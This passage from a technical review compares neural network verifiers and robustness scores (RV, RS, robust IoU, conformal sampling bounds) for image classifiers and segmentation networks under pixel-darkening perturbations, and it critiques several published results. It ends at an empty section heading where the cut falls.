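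The verifier reduces the work by first calculating a rough range for each value from the limits on each coefficient. If the range is entirely positive or entirely negative, the ReLU needs no linear program, so the verifier solves linear programs only for the remaining values. Even so, the ReLU and max-pooling layers took most of the time in one test on VGG19, while the convolutional and fully connected layers took very little.

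*Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability* lets the user solve only a chosen percentage of the linear programs. A value whose program isn't solved can keep its rough range. The proof remains sound because a wider range produces a larger triangle that contains the smaller one.

But with the larger triangle, the verifier may no longer be able to certify the image. Suppose it used a range of −3 to 3 for z₂ in the two-pixel network, when the true range is −2 to 2. The upper bound on h₂ would rise from 0.5z₂ + 1 to 0.5z₂ + 1.5, and the guaranteed lead would fall from 0.1 to −0.4. The rough method gives exact ranges in the first layer of this network, but its ranges tend to become too wide in deeper layers.

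In the 2021 experiments, the time savings were significant on networks where ReLU layers take up most of the analysis time, including classifiers. The percentage of programs solved can change the verdict, so it belongs in any report of the results.

### Charon: search, proof and splitting

Another way to get a tighter bound is to divide the set of images and prove each part separately, as Charon does. It first searches for a failure with projected gradient descent. If it finds none, it attempts a proof with intervals or zonotopes. If the proof fails, it splits one pixel's range in two and repeats the process on each part.

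In the two-pixel network, we can cut the set at x₁ = 0.9. On the half with x₁ below 0.9, h₂ is at most 1, so intervals guarantee a lead of 0.6. On the other half, intervals still give a lower bound of only −0.4 on the lead. But z₁ is never negative there, so its ReLU needs no relaxation, and zonotopes guarantee a lead of about 0.27. After one cut, the two methods together certify the whole set, which neither could do before.

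Charon uses a learned policy to choose the type of proof and where to make the cut. The policy uses four measurements, including how close the search came to a failure and how large the input region is. Anderson and colleagues trained it on 12 properties of a network for aircraft collision avoidance, then used it on image classifiers without retraining.

The tests of Charon on the brightening rule used three fully connected networks for MNIST, three for the small colour photographs of CIFAR, and one convolutional network. The fully connected networks had three to nine layers, with 100 or 200 units in each interior layer. In the comparison with AI², the analyser of Gehr and colleagues, each problem had a limit of 1,000 seconds of processor time. AI² ran in two versions, one tracking a single zonotope and the other up to 64 at once. The comparisons with ReluVal and Reluplex excluded the convolutional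 network, which those tools couldn't handle.

| Compared with | Problems | Problems solved by Charon | Speed on problems both solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI², one zonotope | 602 | 84.7% more | 1.12 times as fast |
| AI², up to 64 zonotopes | 602 | 59.7% more | 6.15 times as fast |
| ReluVal | 585 | 2.6 times as many | not reported |
| Reluplex | 585 | 16.6 times as many | not reported |

"Solved" here means either certified or falsified, and AI² cannot falsify anything. If Charon solved 59.7% more problems than the 64-zonotope version of AI², its advantage was at most about 225 of the 602 problems. Charon falsified at least 123 problems, so search accounts for more than half of that advantage. The table is therefore weaker evidence for the quality of Charon's proofs than it seems.

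The comparison with ReluVal on robust problems alone is better evidence about proofs. ReluVal solved between 35% and 70% of the robust problems that Charon solved. Both tools split the input region, but ReluVal uses a fixed strategy and calculates bounds differently, so Charon's learned policy may not explain the whole difference.

Anderson and colleagues had no access to the original AI², so they wrote their own version using the same underlying library as Charon. The 64-zonotope version timed out on every problem for the convolutional network.

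### Hybrid zonotopes

Zhang and Xu reduce the need for relaxation by using hybrid zonotopes, which can represent a bend. An ordinary zonotope's coefficients vary continuously between −1 and 1. A hybrid zonotope adds coefficients that can only be −1 or 1, along with linear equations that link the coefficients. The added coefficients act as switches, so one hybrid zonotope can represent both straight pieces of a ReLU's graph without including the triangle between them.

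The representation grows with the number of neurons, so Zhang and Xu simplify the network in two ways. They first remove neurons that have little influence on the next layer. They measure a neuron's influence by multiplying the width of its range by the sum of the absolute values of its outgoing weights. If the product is below a chosen limit, they replace the neuron with an interval that covers everything it could have contributed.

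They also use the triangle for ReLUs whose range lies mostly on one side of zero. In the two-pixel network, z₁ ranges from −1 to 3 and z₂ from −2 to 2, so a suitable setting would use a triangle for h₁ and represent h₂ exactly. This happens to give the exact minimum of 0.6, because the minimum depends only on the lower sides of h₁'s triangle. With both simplifications switched off, the whole analysis is exact.

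Zhang and Xu tested near-blackout darkening on two convolutional networks for MNIST, using 1,000 randomly selected images. They compared their hybrid zonotope method with α-CROWN at its default settings. Each cell gives their result first, then α-CROWN's.

| Network | Threshold | δ | Certified (%) | Average seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 245 | 0.01 | 86.2 / 86.2 | 0.51 / 0.26 |
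| Small | 230 | 0.015 | 80.9 / 80.9 | 0.71 / 0.34 |
| Small | 200 | 0.05 | 69.2 / 67.9 | 1.75 / 0.59 |
| Large | 245 | 0.01 | 86.5 / 86.5 | 0.81 / 0.32 |
| Large | 230 | 0.015 | 80.5 / 80.4 | 1.42 / 0.41 |
| Large | 200 | 0.05 | 68.8 / 66.7 | 3.60 / 0.66 |

The methods perform almost identically on the two easier settings. On the hardest setting, hybrid zonotopes certify 13 more images for the small network and 21 more for the large one. Zhang and Xu describe the computation times as comparable, but their method takes between two and five and a half times as long.

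The results don't show why the other images remain uncertified. Zhang and Xu don't report a search for counterexamples, so some of these images may be robust. Running the network on the blacked-out version of each image could have settled some of these cases with very little computation.

### What a certified percentage measures

A certified percentage depends on the verifier as well as the network. In the ImageStar digit experiment, for example, the medium network scored 88% with one verifier and 38% with another at the same setting. Both figures are correct lower limits on the share of images for which the network is robust, not estimates of that share.

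The falsified percentage sets the upper limit, as it did for the Airbus network. A better verifier or a longer search can bring the two limits closer together without changing the network. Certificates from different sound verifiers can be combined, since an image needs only one valid proof.

A method's results also depend on its implementation. For the digit experiment, Tran and colleagues wrote their own versions of the zonotope and polytope methods, and the zonotope version proved nothing. In their comparison with ERAN, which also uses zonotopes, ImageStar certified at most two more images out of 48. The networks and sets were different, so this doesn't prove that their zonotope version was faulty, but it is a reason not to attribute its score of zero to zonotopes in general.

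Some networks are easier to verify than others, so a comparison between networks can be unfair even with the same verifier. The 2021 segmentation study found that networks with fewer ReLU layers were more robust and also easier to verify. From certified percentages alone, we cannot tell how much of an improvement comes from fewer real failures and how much from easier proofs. Reporting the number of falsified cases as well helps to separate the two.

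### Current verifiers

Most leading verifiers now combine search, relaxation and splitting. The annual VNN-COMP competition compares them on rented cloud machines of equal cost, and each team chooses a type with or without a graphics processor. Kaulen and colleagues give the 2025 ranking:

| Place | Tool | Main approach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | optimised linear bounds, with splitting of uncertain ReLUs or input ranges |
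| 2 | NeuralSAT | logical reasoning over ReLU cases, combined with relaxations |
| 3 | PyRAT | zonotopes, with splitting of inputs or ReLUs |
| 4 | CORA | zonotopes on graphics processors, with splitting |
| 5 | NNV | star sets and ImageStars |
| 6 | nnenum | star sets and ImageStars, with several levels of approximation |
| 7 | SobolBox | – |

α,β-CROWN extends the α-CROWN method that Zhang and Xu used for comparison. Its team had already won four years in a row by 2024, according to Wyllie (2024), in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*. The added β part handles splitting. In the two-pixel network, a single split on the sign of z₂ would be enough to raise the guaranteed lead from 0.1 to the exact 0.6.

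NNV, the tool that contains ImageStar, still uses relaxed reachability. It first tests a fixed number of sample images for failures. If it finds none, it usually runs the relaxed analysis, then a tighter approximation and finally, where possible, the exact method. For larger networks, it also has a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

A tool earns 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample, nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and −150 for a wrong answer. If two tools disagree, the one that claims a counterexample must provide the input, and the organisers run the network on it. This rule is useful outside the competition too, because far more people can check a counterexample than a proof. Rounding errors can invalidate a proof when the guaranteed lead is very close to zero. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for these errors.

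The ranking combines scores from many benchmarks, including aircraft collision avoidance and large image classifiers, so it doesn't show which tool is best on brightness sets. It also depends on how many benchmarks each tool supports. CORA, for example, came fourth with nine benchmarks. The next competition was scheduled for July 2026 (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*), so the order may have changed since.

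These tools need little adaptation for a brightness attack. The competition's file format accepts a lower and an upper limit for each input, which is enough to describe any of the box sets. The file must also define failure as some other class scoring at least as high as the correct one. The verifier certifies the image by proving that no input within the limits causes a failure.

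## Scoring a segmentation network under attack

A segmentation network classifies every pixel, so a verifier must bound hundreds or thousands of leads for each image. For an MNIST digit, the network labels 784 pixels. In *Quantifying Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation Networks Using TensorStars*, Stuart and Duggirala (2025) verify a network that labels each of 32,768 voxels, the pixels of a three-dimensional scan, as kidney or background.

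Researchers judge each output pixel separately and combine the results into a score. If an image passed only when every output pixel kept its label, it would fail whether the network mislabeled one pixel on the edge of a digit or lost the whole digit. Pal and colleagues add that no single pixel determines which object the network has found, because that depends on a cluster of pixels with the same label.

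### A verdict for each output pixel

The last layer gives each output pixel one score per class. The verifier bounds these scores and lists the classes that could score highest at that pixel for some image in the input set. If the network labels a pixel "background" on the original image, for example, this list determines the verdict for that pixel.

| Classes that could score highest | Verdict | Reason |
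|---|---|---|
| background | robust | no other class can win |
| 7 | non-robust | background cannot win |
| 1 or 7 | non-robust | either label is a change |
| background or 7 | unknown | 7 may be on the list only because the bounds are loose |

An exact analysis lists a class only if some allowed image produces it, so it can change the last verdict to "non-robust". Pal and colleagues used the approximate ImageStar method, which can't do this.

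If the input set contains the original image, as it does for slight darkening, the original label is always on the list of possible labels. The approximate method can then return "robust" or "unknown" but never "non-robust". To show that a label changes, we have to run the network on altered images. This takes little compute, because one run labels every output pixel and may settle many unknowns at once.

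Different altered images may change the labels of different output pixels. Suppose darkening the left of a digit changes ten labels there, darkening the right changes ten others, and darkening both sides changes none. All 20 pixels are non-robust, but no altered image changes more than ten of them. The number of certified pixels is therefore a lower limit on how many labels stay the same in any one altered image, and the true minimum may be higher.

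### RV, RS and robust IoU

Pal and colleagues take the robustness value (RV) and robustness sensitivity (RS) from the 2021 study *Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability*, which also uses a robust version of intersection-over-union (IoU). The first two are simple ratios:

RV = N_robust / N_pixels × 100%

RS = (N_nonrobust + N_unknown) / N_attacked

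N_attacked is the number of attacked input pixels, and the other counts refer to output pixels. Every output pixel is robust, non-robust or unknown, so RS equals N_pixels × (1 − RV) / N_attacked, with RV written as a fraction.

IoU compares two label maps, one class at a time. For class p, the intersection is the number of pixels with that label in both maps, and the union is the number with that label in at least one. Robust IoU compares a reference map with the verified output under attack and averages over L classes:

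IoU_p = intersection_p / union_p

R_IoU = (IoU₁ + … + IoU_L) / L

### The 4 by 4 example

Pal and colleagues illustrate the scores on their 4 by 4 image. The network labels the top three pixels of the third column as the digit 1 and the other 13 as background. The attack lets two background pixels darken from 254 to 253. They assume that this darkening changes two background labels to 7.

Fourteen of the 16 labels stay the same, so RV is 14/16 = 0.875. Two labels change and the attack covers two pixels, so RS is 2/2 = 1. The IoU calculation involves three classes.

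| Class | Intersection | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| background | 11 | 13 | 0.846 |
| 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The average is 0.6154, the published figure. It includes class 7, which doesn't occur in the original map, as a third class with a score of zero. Averaging over the two true classes gives a robust IoU of 0.923. Averaging over all 11 classes in the dataset (the ten digits and the background) gives 0.895 if the eight classes that appear in neither map each score 1. Pal (2024), in *Reachability-Based Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, defines L as the number of classes without specifying which ones, but repeats the figure of 0.6154, which requires L to be 3.

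The number of classes averaged can determine whether a network passes. The benchmark's example specification requires an RV of at least 0.9 and a robust IoU of at least 0.8. The network fails on RV. On robust IoU, it fails when the average covers three classes but passes when it covers two or 11. The benchmark gives inconsistent upper limits for RS, 100 in the text and 0.8 in the specification file.

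Averaging over stray classes also makes the score erratic. If only one background pixel had changed to 7, robust IoU would be 0.641. The first wrong pixel would lower the score by 0.359, and a second pixel changed to 7 would lower it by only 0.026. But if the second pixel had changed to 3 instead, the average would cover four classes and the score would drop to 0.462.

The formula also doesn't specify what label unknown pixels should have in the verified map. If the verifier had left the two pixels unknown and we left them blank, class 7 would disappear from the calculation and the score would rise from 0.615 to 0.923. Under this convention, a network can score higher when the verifier leaves a pixel unknown than when it proves that the pixel's label changes.

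### Results on MNIST and M2NIST

Pal and colleagues ran their capped slight-darkening attack on three MNIST networks, using 100 images. They published the average scores as plots with the following scales.

| Score | Range of the plot |
|---|---|
| RV | 99.985% to 100% |
| RS | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Robust IoU | 0.97 to 1 |

RV and robust IoU fell steadily as the number of attacked pixels rose, while RS showed no consistent trend. Even at its lowest, RV corresponds to a loss of about 0.12 output pixels per image, or 12 pixels across all 100 images. These pixels are probably unknown rather than proven failures, since the analysis was approximate and the set of attacked images appears to include the original. The attack changed at most five pixels by one grey level, which is too mild to test the networks much.

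Robust IoU may have fallen much further than RV. If a digit covers 100 pixels, losing one of them lowers the digit's IoU by 0.01 and the average over two classes by about 0.005. Twelve such losses spread over 100 images would leave average robust IoU above 0.999. Pixels labelled as a class that isn't in the image would explain a larger fall. Just one such pixel lowers an image's score to about two thirds, because the extra class scores zero and the average is then over three classes. Nine such images in 100 would lower the average to 0.97.

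The 2021 study used MNIST and M2NIST, whose images measure 64 by 84 pixels and contain up to three digits that don't overlap. A segmentation network usually shrinks the image to extract features and then enlarges the result to label every pixel. Besides the benefit of fewer ReLU layers, the study's main findings were that average pooling for shrinking and transposed convolution for enlarging helped make networks accurate, robust and easy to verify.

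This fits how the verifier works. Transposed convolution spreads each value over a patch using fixed weights, so the verifier can compute its effect on an ImageStar exactly, as it can for average pooling.

### Own labels and correct labels

Pal and colleagues define a robust pixel as one that keeps its correct classification under attack. Manzanas Lopez, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *NNV 2.0*, likewise describe the score as the percentage of pixels "correctly classified despite the adversarial attack". Stuart and Duggirala instead compare each pixel's label under attack with the one the network gives it on the original scan.

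We can call these correct-label and own-label robustness. The first requires ground truth, a reference map of the correct labels. When the input set contains the original image, the two definitions give different results in only one case.

| Label on the original image | Under attack | Own-label verdict | Correct-label verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | never changes | robust | robust |
| correct | can change | non-robust | non-robust |
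| wrong | never changes | robust | non-robust |
| wrong | can change | non-robust | non-robust |

Correct-label RV therefore cannot exceed the network's ordinary pixel accuracy. The three MNIST networks label between 96.9% and 97.3% of pixels correctly without an attack, yet their average RV is at least 99.985%. The experiment must have used the networks' own labels, contrary to the definition, unless the 100 random images were far easier than the rest of the dataset. Robust IoU shows the same mismatch. Its formula uses ground truth, but its published averages are at least 0.97, well above the networks' ordinary mean IoU of 0.83 to 0.87.

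The difference is large for these networks. The most accurate one mislabels about 21 of 784 pixels on an ordinary image, while the attack leaves at most about 0.12 pixels uncertified. That network's correct-label RV would be about 97.3%, and almost all of the shortfall from 100% would come from errors it makes without the attack.

Near-blackout darkening adds another case because the original image isn't in the set. A network might mislabel a pixel on the original but label it correctly on every darkened version, which makes the pixel robust under the correct-label definition but non-robust under the own-label one.

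Own-label scores isolate the effect of the attack and can be computed on unannotated images. But a network that labels every pixel "background" has an own-label RV of 100% and a robust IoU of 1, and correct-label scores are needed to show that it segments poorly.

*Improved Noise and Attack Robustness for Semantic Segmentation by Using Multi-Task Training* (2020) divides a network's mean IoU under attack by its mean IoU without the attack, both measured against ground truth, in order to compare networks of different accuracy fairly. The ratio can still favour the worse network. If one network's mean IoU falls from 0.80 to 0.72 and another's from 0.60 to 0.57, the ratios are 0.90 and 0.95, although the first network is better both with and without the attack. Both IoU values should therefore be reported with the ratio.

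### How the background inflates RV

RV gives every output pixel the same weight, and most pixels in these datasets are background. If a digit covers 100 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image and the attack erases it, RV is still 87%. In an M2NIST image, which has 5,376 pixels, losing 100 pixels leaves RV at 98%. Ordinary accuracy has the same weakness. One of the benchmark's M2NIST networks labels 96.6% of pixels correctly but has a mean IoU of only 0.62.

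To avoid this, Stuart and Duggirala divide by the size of the object instead of the size of the image. Their fragility score is the number of voxels whose label can change, divided by the number the network labels as kidney on the original scan. A score of 0 means no label can change, and a score of 1 means as many labels can change as there are kidney voxels. The score can exceed 1 if the attack also changes the labels of many background voxels to kidney.

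They tested three kidney scans with a near-blackout rule. The table gives the results for one scan at δ = 0.005. We calculated RV and RS from the published counts, and the fragility figures come from Stuart and Duggirala.

| Threshold | Attacked voxels | Misclassified | Unknown | RV | RS | Fragility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 99.997% | 1.00 | 0.006 |
| 200 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 99.985% | 1.25 | 0.03 |
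| 180 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 99.982% | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 128 | 50 | 41 | 1 | 99.872% | 0.84 | 0.25 |

At the lowest threshold, the number of misclassified voxels is about a quarter of the number in the kidney. RV is still almost 99.9%, so anyone who saw only RV would conclude that the attack had no effect.

Tripling δ to 0.015 at the three higher thresholds didn't change the number of misclassified voxels, as we would expect if these verdicts depend mainly on the blacked-out scan. It did slow the proofs, and at a threshold of 200 the running time rose from 57 minutes to almost eight hours. At a threshold of 128, the verifier didn't finish within a week even at δ = 0.01.

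Percentages that measure fragility also need a clearly stated denominator. The paper's abstract reports that attacking less than 3% of input voxels can make the network misclassify up to 20% of output voxels. That would be more than 6,500 voxels, but no published count of misclassified voxels exceeds 41. The introduction describes the same 20% as a change in the kidney segmentation, which fits the counts.

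### Why RS can fall as the attack grows

In the kidney table, the number of misclassified or unknown voxels rises from 1 to 42 as the threshold falls, but RS drops from 1.00 to 0.84 because the number of attacked voxels grows 50-fold. RS can fall this way whenever the attack adds pixels that matter less than the earlier ones. This may also be why Pal and colleagues saw no steady trend in RS, though they attribute the lack of a trend to the distribution and complexity of the perturbations.

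They describe RS as the average number of output pixels affected when one input pixel is attacked. The formula doesn't measure this, because the attack can change all its pixels together. Suppose darkening either of two input pixels alone changes no labels, but darkening both changes the labels of ten output pixels. RS is then 5, although it would be 0 by their description.

RS also depends heavily on the verifier. If an attack on five pixels changes one label and the verifier leaves one other pixel unknown, RS is 0.4. For the same network and attack, a less precise verifier that leaves nine other pixels unknown gives an RS of 2. When no pixel reaches the threshold, RS is undefined because its denominator is zero.

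### A lower limit on IoU for each class

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) offers a better way to handle IoU under attack. An attacker can lower a class's IoU either by making the network mislabel pixels that belong to the class, which shrinks the intersection, or by making it assign other pixels to the class, which enlarges the union. For an attacker with a limited budget for changing the image, the paper's algorithm looks for the split of that budget between the two methods that gives the lowest IoU.

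In a box set, the pixels don't share a budget, so we can simply assume that every uncertified output pixel changes in the most damaging way. Suppose a class has T pixels in the reference map and the verifier fails to certify a of them. Suppose also that the class is on the verifier's list of possible labels for b pixels outside it. Then, for every image in the input set,

IoU ≥ (T − a) / (T + b)

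For example, with T = 100, a = 10 and b = 5, the IoU is at least 90/105, or about 0.857. This lower bound counts unknown pixels as failures, so a less precise verifier can only lower it. Averaging over the classes in the reference map also removes the problem of stray classes, because a background pixel misclassified as a 7 already lowers the background's IoU.

The limit may be pessimistic, because the uncertified pixels may never all fail on the same image. A search can provide the matching upper limit, but only with the right target. A street scene might have 6,000 road pixels, 3,950 pavement pixels and 50 pedestrian pixels, all labelled correctly before the attack.

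| Effect of the attack | Pixel accuracy | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 200 road pixels become pavement | 98.0% | 0.973 |
| all 50 pedestrian pixels become pavement | 99.5% | 0.663 |

A search that minimises accuracy would select the first attack and could miss the loss of the pedestrian. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* therefore uses some attacks to minimise accuracy and others to minimise mean IoU. Its combined attacks show that earlier ones severely overestimated the robustness of segmentation networks.

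*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024) also found that a stronger set of attacks sharply lowered the known upper limits on robustness, in many cases to zero. Both papers concern search in general rather than brightness rules, but they give reason to distrust a high score that rests on a single weak search.

### Scores to report together

The most useful result is a table of verdicts for each class, because readers can calculate most of the other scores from it. A full report for one attack setting would contain:

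- the number of attacked input pixels, and the numbers of certified, falsified and unknown output pixels for each class in the reference map
- RV for the whole image and for the object pixels alone
- the lower limit on IoU for each class, and the average over the classes in the reference map
- the lowest accuracy and lowest mean IoU that a search found on any single altered image
- the network's accuracy and mean IoU without an attack, and whether the reference map contains its own labels or the correct ones

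If ground truth is available, it makes sense to report both own-label and correct-label scores. RS is optional and mainly useful for comparison with earlier papers, and only when the verifier and the number of attacked pixels are the same.

For the 4 by 4 example, the entry could read: "Two pixels were attacked, and the output was scored against the network's own labels. For digit 1, all 3 output pixels were certified, and the IoU is at least 1. For the background, 11 of 13 output pixels were certified and 2 were falsified, and the IoU is at least 0.846. The RV is 87.5% overall and 100% on the digit."

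## Estimating robustness by sampling

Every score for a segmentation network requires a verdict for each output pixel, which a verifier may be unable to provide on full-size images. Hashemi and colleagues tried two verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NNV, on three segmentation networks with 5 to 15 million parameters. Both ran out of memory on a machine with 48 GB of GPU memory and 512 GB of RAM. The largest output came from a street-scene network, which returns 12 class scores for each of 720 × 960 pixels, or about 8.3 million numbers.

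Two 2025 methods from the same researchers estimate robustness by sampling instead of proving it. They run the network on thousands of randomly darkened versions of an image and use the results to bound its output on further random versions. *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks* approximates the large network with a small one that a verifier can handle. The other method doesn't use a verifier. Both rely on conformal inference, a statistical technique that uses a sample of past errors to bound a future one.

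### Conformal inference

Suppose we draw 8,000 images independently from some distribution, record a prediction error on each, and take the second-largest error as our bound. We want to know how often the error on a new image from the same distribution will exceed this bound.

Let q be the value that 99.9% of errors in the distribution stay below. Our bound covers less than 99.9% of new images only if it falls below q, which means that at most one of our 8,000 errors was above q. We would expect eight. The probability of seeing none or one is

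0.999^8000 + 8000 × 0.001 × 0.999^7999 ≈ 0.0003 + 0.0027 = 0.003

So we can be 99.7% confident that the bound has a coverage of at least 99.9%, meaning that it holds for at least that share of new images. The confidence is below 100% because the calibration set (the 8,000 images that fix the bound) may be unrepresentative. Even if the bound does reach that coverage, up to 0.1% of new images may fall outside it.

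More generally, if we draw m errors and use the ℓ-th smallest as the bound, the coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and m + 1 − ℓ. This holds for any distribution of errors, as long as the new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images. The table shows four settings that the two papers use and the confidence this formula gives for each.

| Calibration images | Error used as the bound | Coverage | Confidence |
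|---|---|---|---|
| 921 | second largest | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 8,000 | second largest | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| 100,000 | second largest | 0.9999 | 0.9995 |
| 200,000 | third largest | 0.9999 | 0.9999995 |

For the first row, Hashemi and colleagues print a confidence of 0.997, which is lower than necessary but still valid.

### Bounding millions of scores at once

A segmentation network produces millions of class scores, so we need a single error that accounts for all of them. Bounding each score separately wouldn't work, because if each of 691,200 pixels had a 0.1% chance of failure, nearly every random image could contain a failed pixel.

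The simplest version of the method handles this as follows:

1. Draw a set of training images from the input set, run the network on them, and record the average and the largest deviation from the average for each score.
2. Draw a separate calibration set. For each calibration image, divide each score's deviation by the largest deviation for that score in training, and keep only the largest of these ratios.
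3. Take the second-largest ratio over the calibration set, R.
4. Give every score an interval around its training average, with a half-width of R times its largest training deviation.

Suppose one pixel's score for "road" averages 2.0 in training and never deviates by more than 0.5, while its score for "pavement" averages 1.2 and never deviates by more than 0.2. If R is 1.1, the intervals are 1.45 to 2.55 for "road" and 0.98 to 1.42 for "pavement". They don't overlap, so "road" is the higher-scoring class.

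R comes from the largest ratio in each image, so the guarantee covers all the scores together, but one erratic score anywhere in the image widens every interval. If R were 3, the intervals in the example would be 0.5 to 3.5 and 0.6 to 1.8, and the pixel would be unknown even though its own scores had barely changed.

### The surrogate network

Both 2025 methods reduce this problem by splitting the network's output into two parts. Most of the output comes from a surrogate, a simpler function that approximates the network and whose scores we can bound over the whole input set. Conformal inference then only has to bound the difference between the network and the surrogate, which is usually much smaller than the variation in the network's output.

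VeriVITAL's *Probabilistic Verification Theory*, part of the documentation for NNV, describes the first method. The method draws random coefficients for the attacked pixels, uses them to darken the image and runs the full network on the result. It then uses principal component analysis to find the few directions along which the outputs vary most. Standard algorithms can't handle millions of scores, so the method finds one direction at a time by gradient ascent, removes that component from every output and repeats.

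Each output is now a short list of numbers, one per direction. The method trains a small ReLU network to predict this list from the darkening coefficients. NNV then bounds the small network's output using star sets, the general form of ImageStars. Conformal inference on fresh images bounds the small network's error, and the method widens the star-set bounds by that amount.

The small network needs one input for every coefficient, and the star-set analysis takes more computation as the number of coefficients grows. This analysis failed when Hashemi and colleagues moved to larger darkened areas.

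### The clipping block

The second method replaces the small network with a geometric operation. It reduces 4,000 training outputs to short lists in the same way and treats each list as a point. The convex hull of these points is the set of all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

For a new image, the method runs the full network, reduces its output and moves the result to the nearest point in the hull. Hashemi and colleagues call this step the clipping block. The nearest point is the one whose largest coordinate difference from the reduced output is smallest, and a linear program can find it. They also tried Euclidean distance, but the computation ran out of memory on retinal scans.

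Running this surrogate takes at least as much compute as running the network, since it contains the network. But its output can't leave the hull, so we know its bounds without a verifier. The lowest and highest values of each score over the hull are the lowest and highest among the 4,000 reduced training outputs.

The calibration images must be separate from the training images. Training outputs are already in the hull, so clipping doesn't change them, and using them would underestimate the error.

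### Reading off the verdicts

Suppose that "road" ranges from 1.6 to 2.4 over the hull and "pavement" from 0.9 to 1.3, and that conformal inference gives an error allowance of 0.1 for each. This widens the intervals to 1.5 to 2.5 and 0.8 to 1.4. They don't overlap, so the pixel can only be labelled "road". It is robust if that was its original label and non-robust otherwise. With an error allowance of 0.2, the intervals would overlap and the result would be "unknown".

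In this method, "robust" has a weaker meaning than in a proof. With 8,000 calibration images, we can be 99.7% confident that, on at least 99.9% of images drawn from the chosen distribution, every pixel marked robust keeps its label. On the remaining images, up to one in a thousand, any number of these labels may change.

The method could make better use of its samples. A sampled image that changes a pixel's label shows that the pixel is not robust, but the published procedure uses only the intervals and may report the pixel as unknown.

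Comparing the intervals separately also ignores the shape of the hull. Suppose the score for "road" ranges from 1.0 to 2.0 and the score for "pavement" is always 0.5 lower. With an error allowance of 0.1 on each score, the intervals overlap, but "road" still leads by at least 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. We could find this bound by computing the smallest lead over the 4,000 reduced outputs and subtracting 0.2.

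If we only want RV, we may not need a surrogate. We could mark every pixel that kept its label by a comfortable margin in the training images, then test 8,000 new images. If at most one new image changes any marked pixel's label, the calculation above gives the same coverage and confidence for all the marked pixels together.

### The 2025 experiments

Hashemi and colleagues tested the clipping-block method on chest X-rays, retinal scans and street scenes, using 200 test images. In each image, they selected between 1% and 6% of the pixels for darkening, choosing at random from those with values above 150.

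| Dataset | Image size | Scores per image | Attacked pixels at 1% | Attacked pixels at 6% | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung Segmentation (X-rays) | 512 × 512 | 262,144 | 2,621 | 15,726 | 5.6 minutes |
| OCTA-500 (retinal scans) | 304 × 304 | 92,416 | 924 | 5,544 | 9.8 minutes |
| CamVid (street scenes) | 720 × 960 | 8,294,400 | 6,912 | 41,472 | 18.3 minutes |

The paper prints the smaller CamVid pixel count as 6192, but 1% of 720 × 960 is 6,912, so the 1 and the 9 are probably swapped. Each pixel has three colour channels, so the CamVid attack has 20,736 coefficients at 1% and 124,416 at 6%. The times are averages over all the experiments on each network, including some with norm balls.

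These areas are far larger than the one to five pixels in the benchmark by Pal and colleagues. Running time depends mainly on the number of samples and how long the network takes to process each one. It depends only slightly on the number of attacked pixels, which is the main advantage of sampling over proof. But each test image needs its own calibration set, and stronger guarantees need larger sets. If time grows in proportion to the number of samples, 100,000 calibration images would take nearly four hours for one street scene.

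Hashemi and colleagues plot average RV against the number of attacked pixels without giving the numerical values. They set the magnitude of the darkening attack to 5/255 but don't define magnitude. Since they describe maximum darkening as zero intensity, they most likely mean that each attacked channel ends up between 0 and 5 grey levels. If they instead mean that each channel falls by at most 5 levels, the attack is much milder and the same RV is much less impressive.

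Hashemi and colleagues also checked how loose the bounds are, using one CamVid image with 6% of its pixels attacked. They drew a million new darkened versions of it and found that the scores left their intervals on about three of them, while a coverage of 0.999 would allow a thousand. The ranges of the observed scores were on average 53% as wide as the intervals. They see it as a promising sign that any images fell outside, since this suggests the bounds aren't too conservative. But they tested only one image, and the gap between three and a thousand suggests that some "unknown" verdicts come from loose bounds.

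### Why random darkening misses the worst image

The guarantee allows one in a thousand randomly drawn images to fail, and an attacker would look for those images rather than draw at random.

This might not matter much with few coefficients. If all the attacked pixels share one coefficient, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the failures can occupy at most a thousandth of that range. But with thousands of independent coefficients, a thousandth of the possible combinations can include every image an attacker would want.

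Suppose we draw 20,736 coefficients for each image, independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, where 0 is the least darkening and 1 the most. Their mean has an expected value of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.289/√20,736, or about 0.002. A mean above 0.51 is five standard deviations above the expected value and occurs in about three of every ten million images. A calibration set of 8,000 images will almost never contain such an image, let alone one in which every coefficient is close to 1.

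Suppose the lead of the correct class at some output pixel is 0.4 − 0.6 × (mean coefficient). In nearly every random image, the lead is within 0.005 of 0.1, so the method is likely to mark the pixel as robust. But if the attacker sets every coefficient to 1, the lead drops to −0.2 and the label changes. Projected gradient descent would find this failure almost at once, because raising any coefficient lowers the lead.

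The missed image is also more realistic, because real light rarely produces the speckle that independent sampling does. A network could therefore score well on this test and still fail when all the attacked pixels darken uniformly.

The effect is smaller if attacked channels vary by only 5 grey levels, as they probably do in these experiments, because all the allowed images are then very similar. The effect remains because small changes that all point the same way can add up over 20,736 channels.

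In both methods, the surrogate's bounds hold for every image in the input set, but they don't solve the problem because they apply only to the surrogate. The bound on the difference between the surrogate and the network comes from random samples, and that difference is likely to be largest for extreme images.

We could improve the distribution by drawing one shared coefficient for the whole darkened area and adding a small independent variation to each pixel, so that the samples include uniformly dark images. The guarantee would then better reflect random changes in lighting. It still wouldn't establish anything certain about the worst case, so we should also run a gradient search.

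### When proof is out of reach

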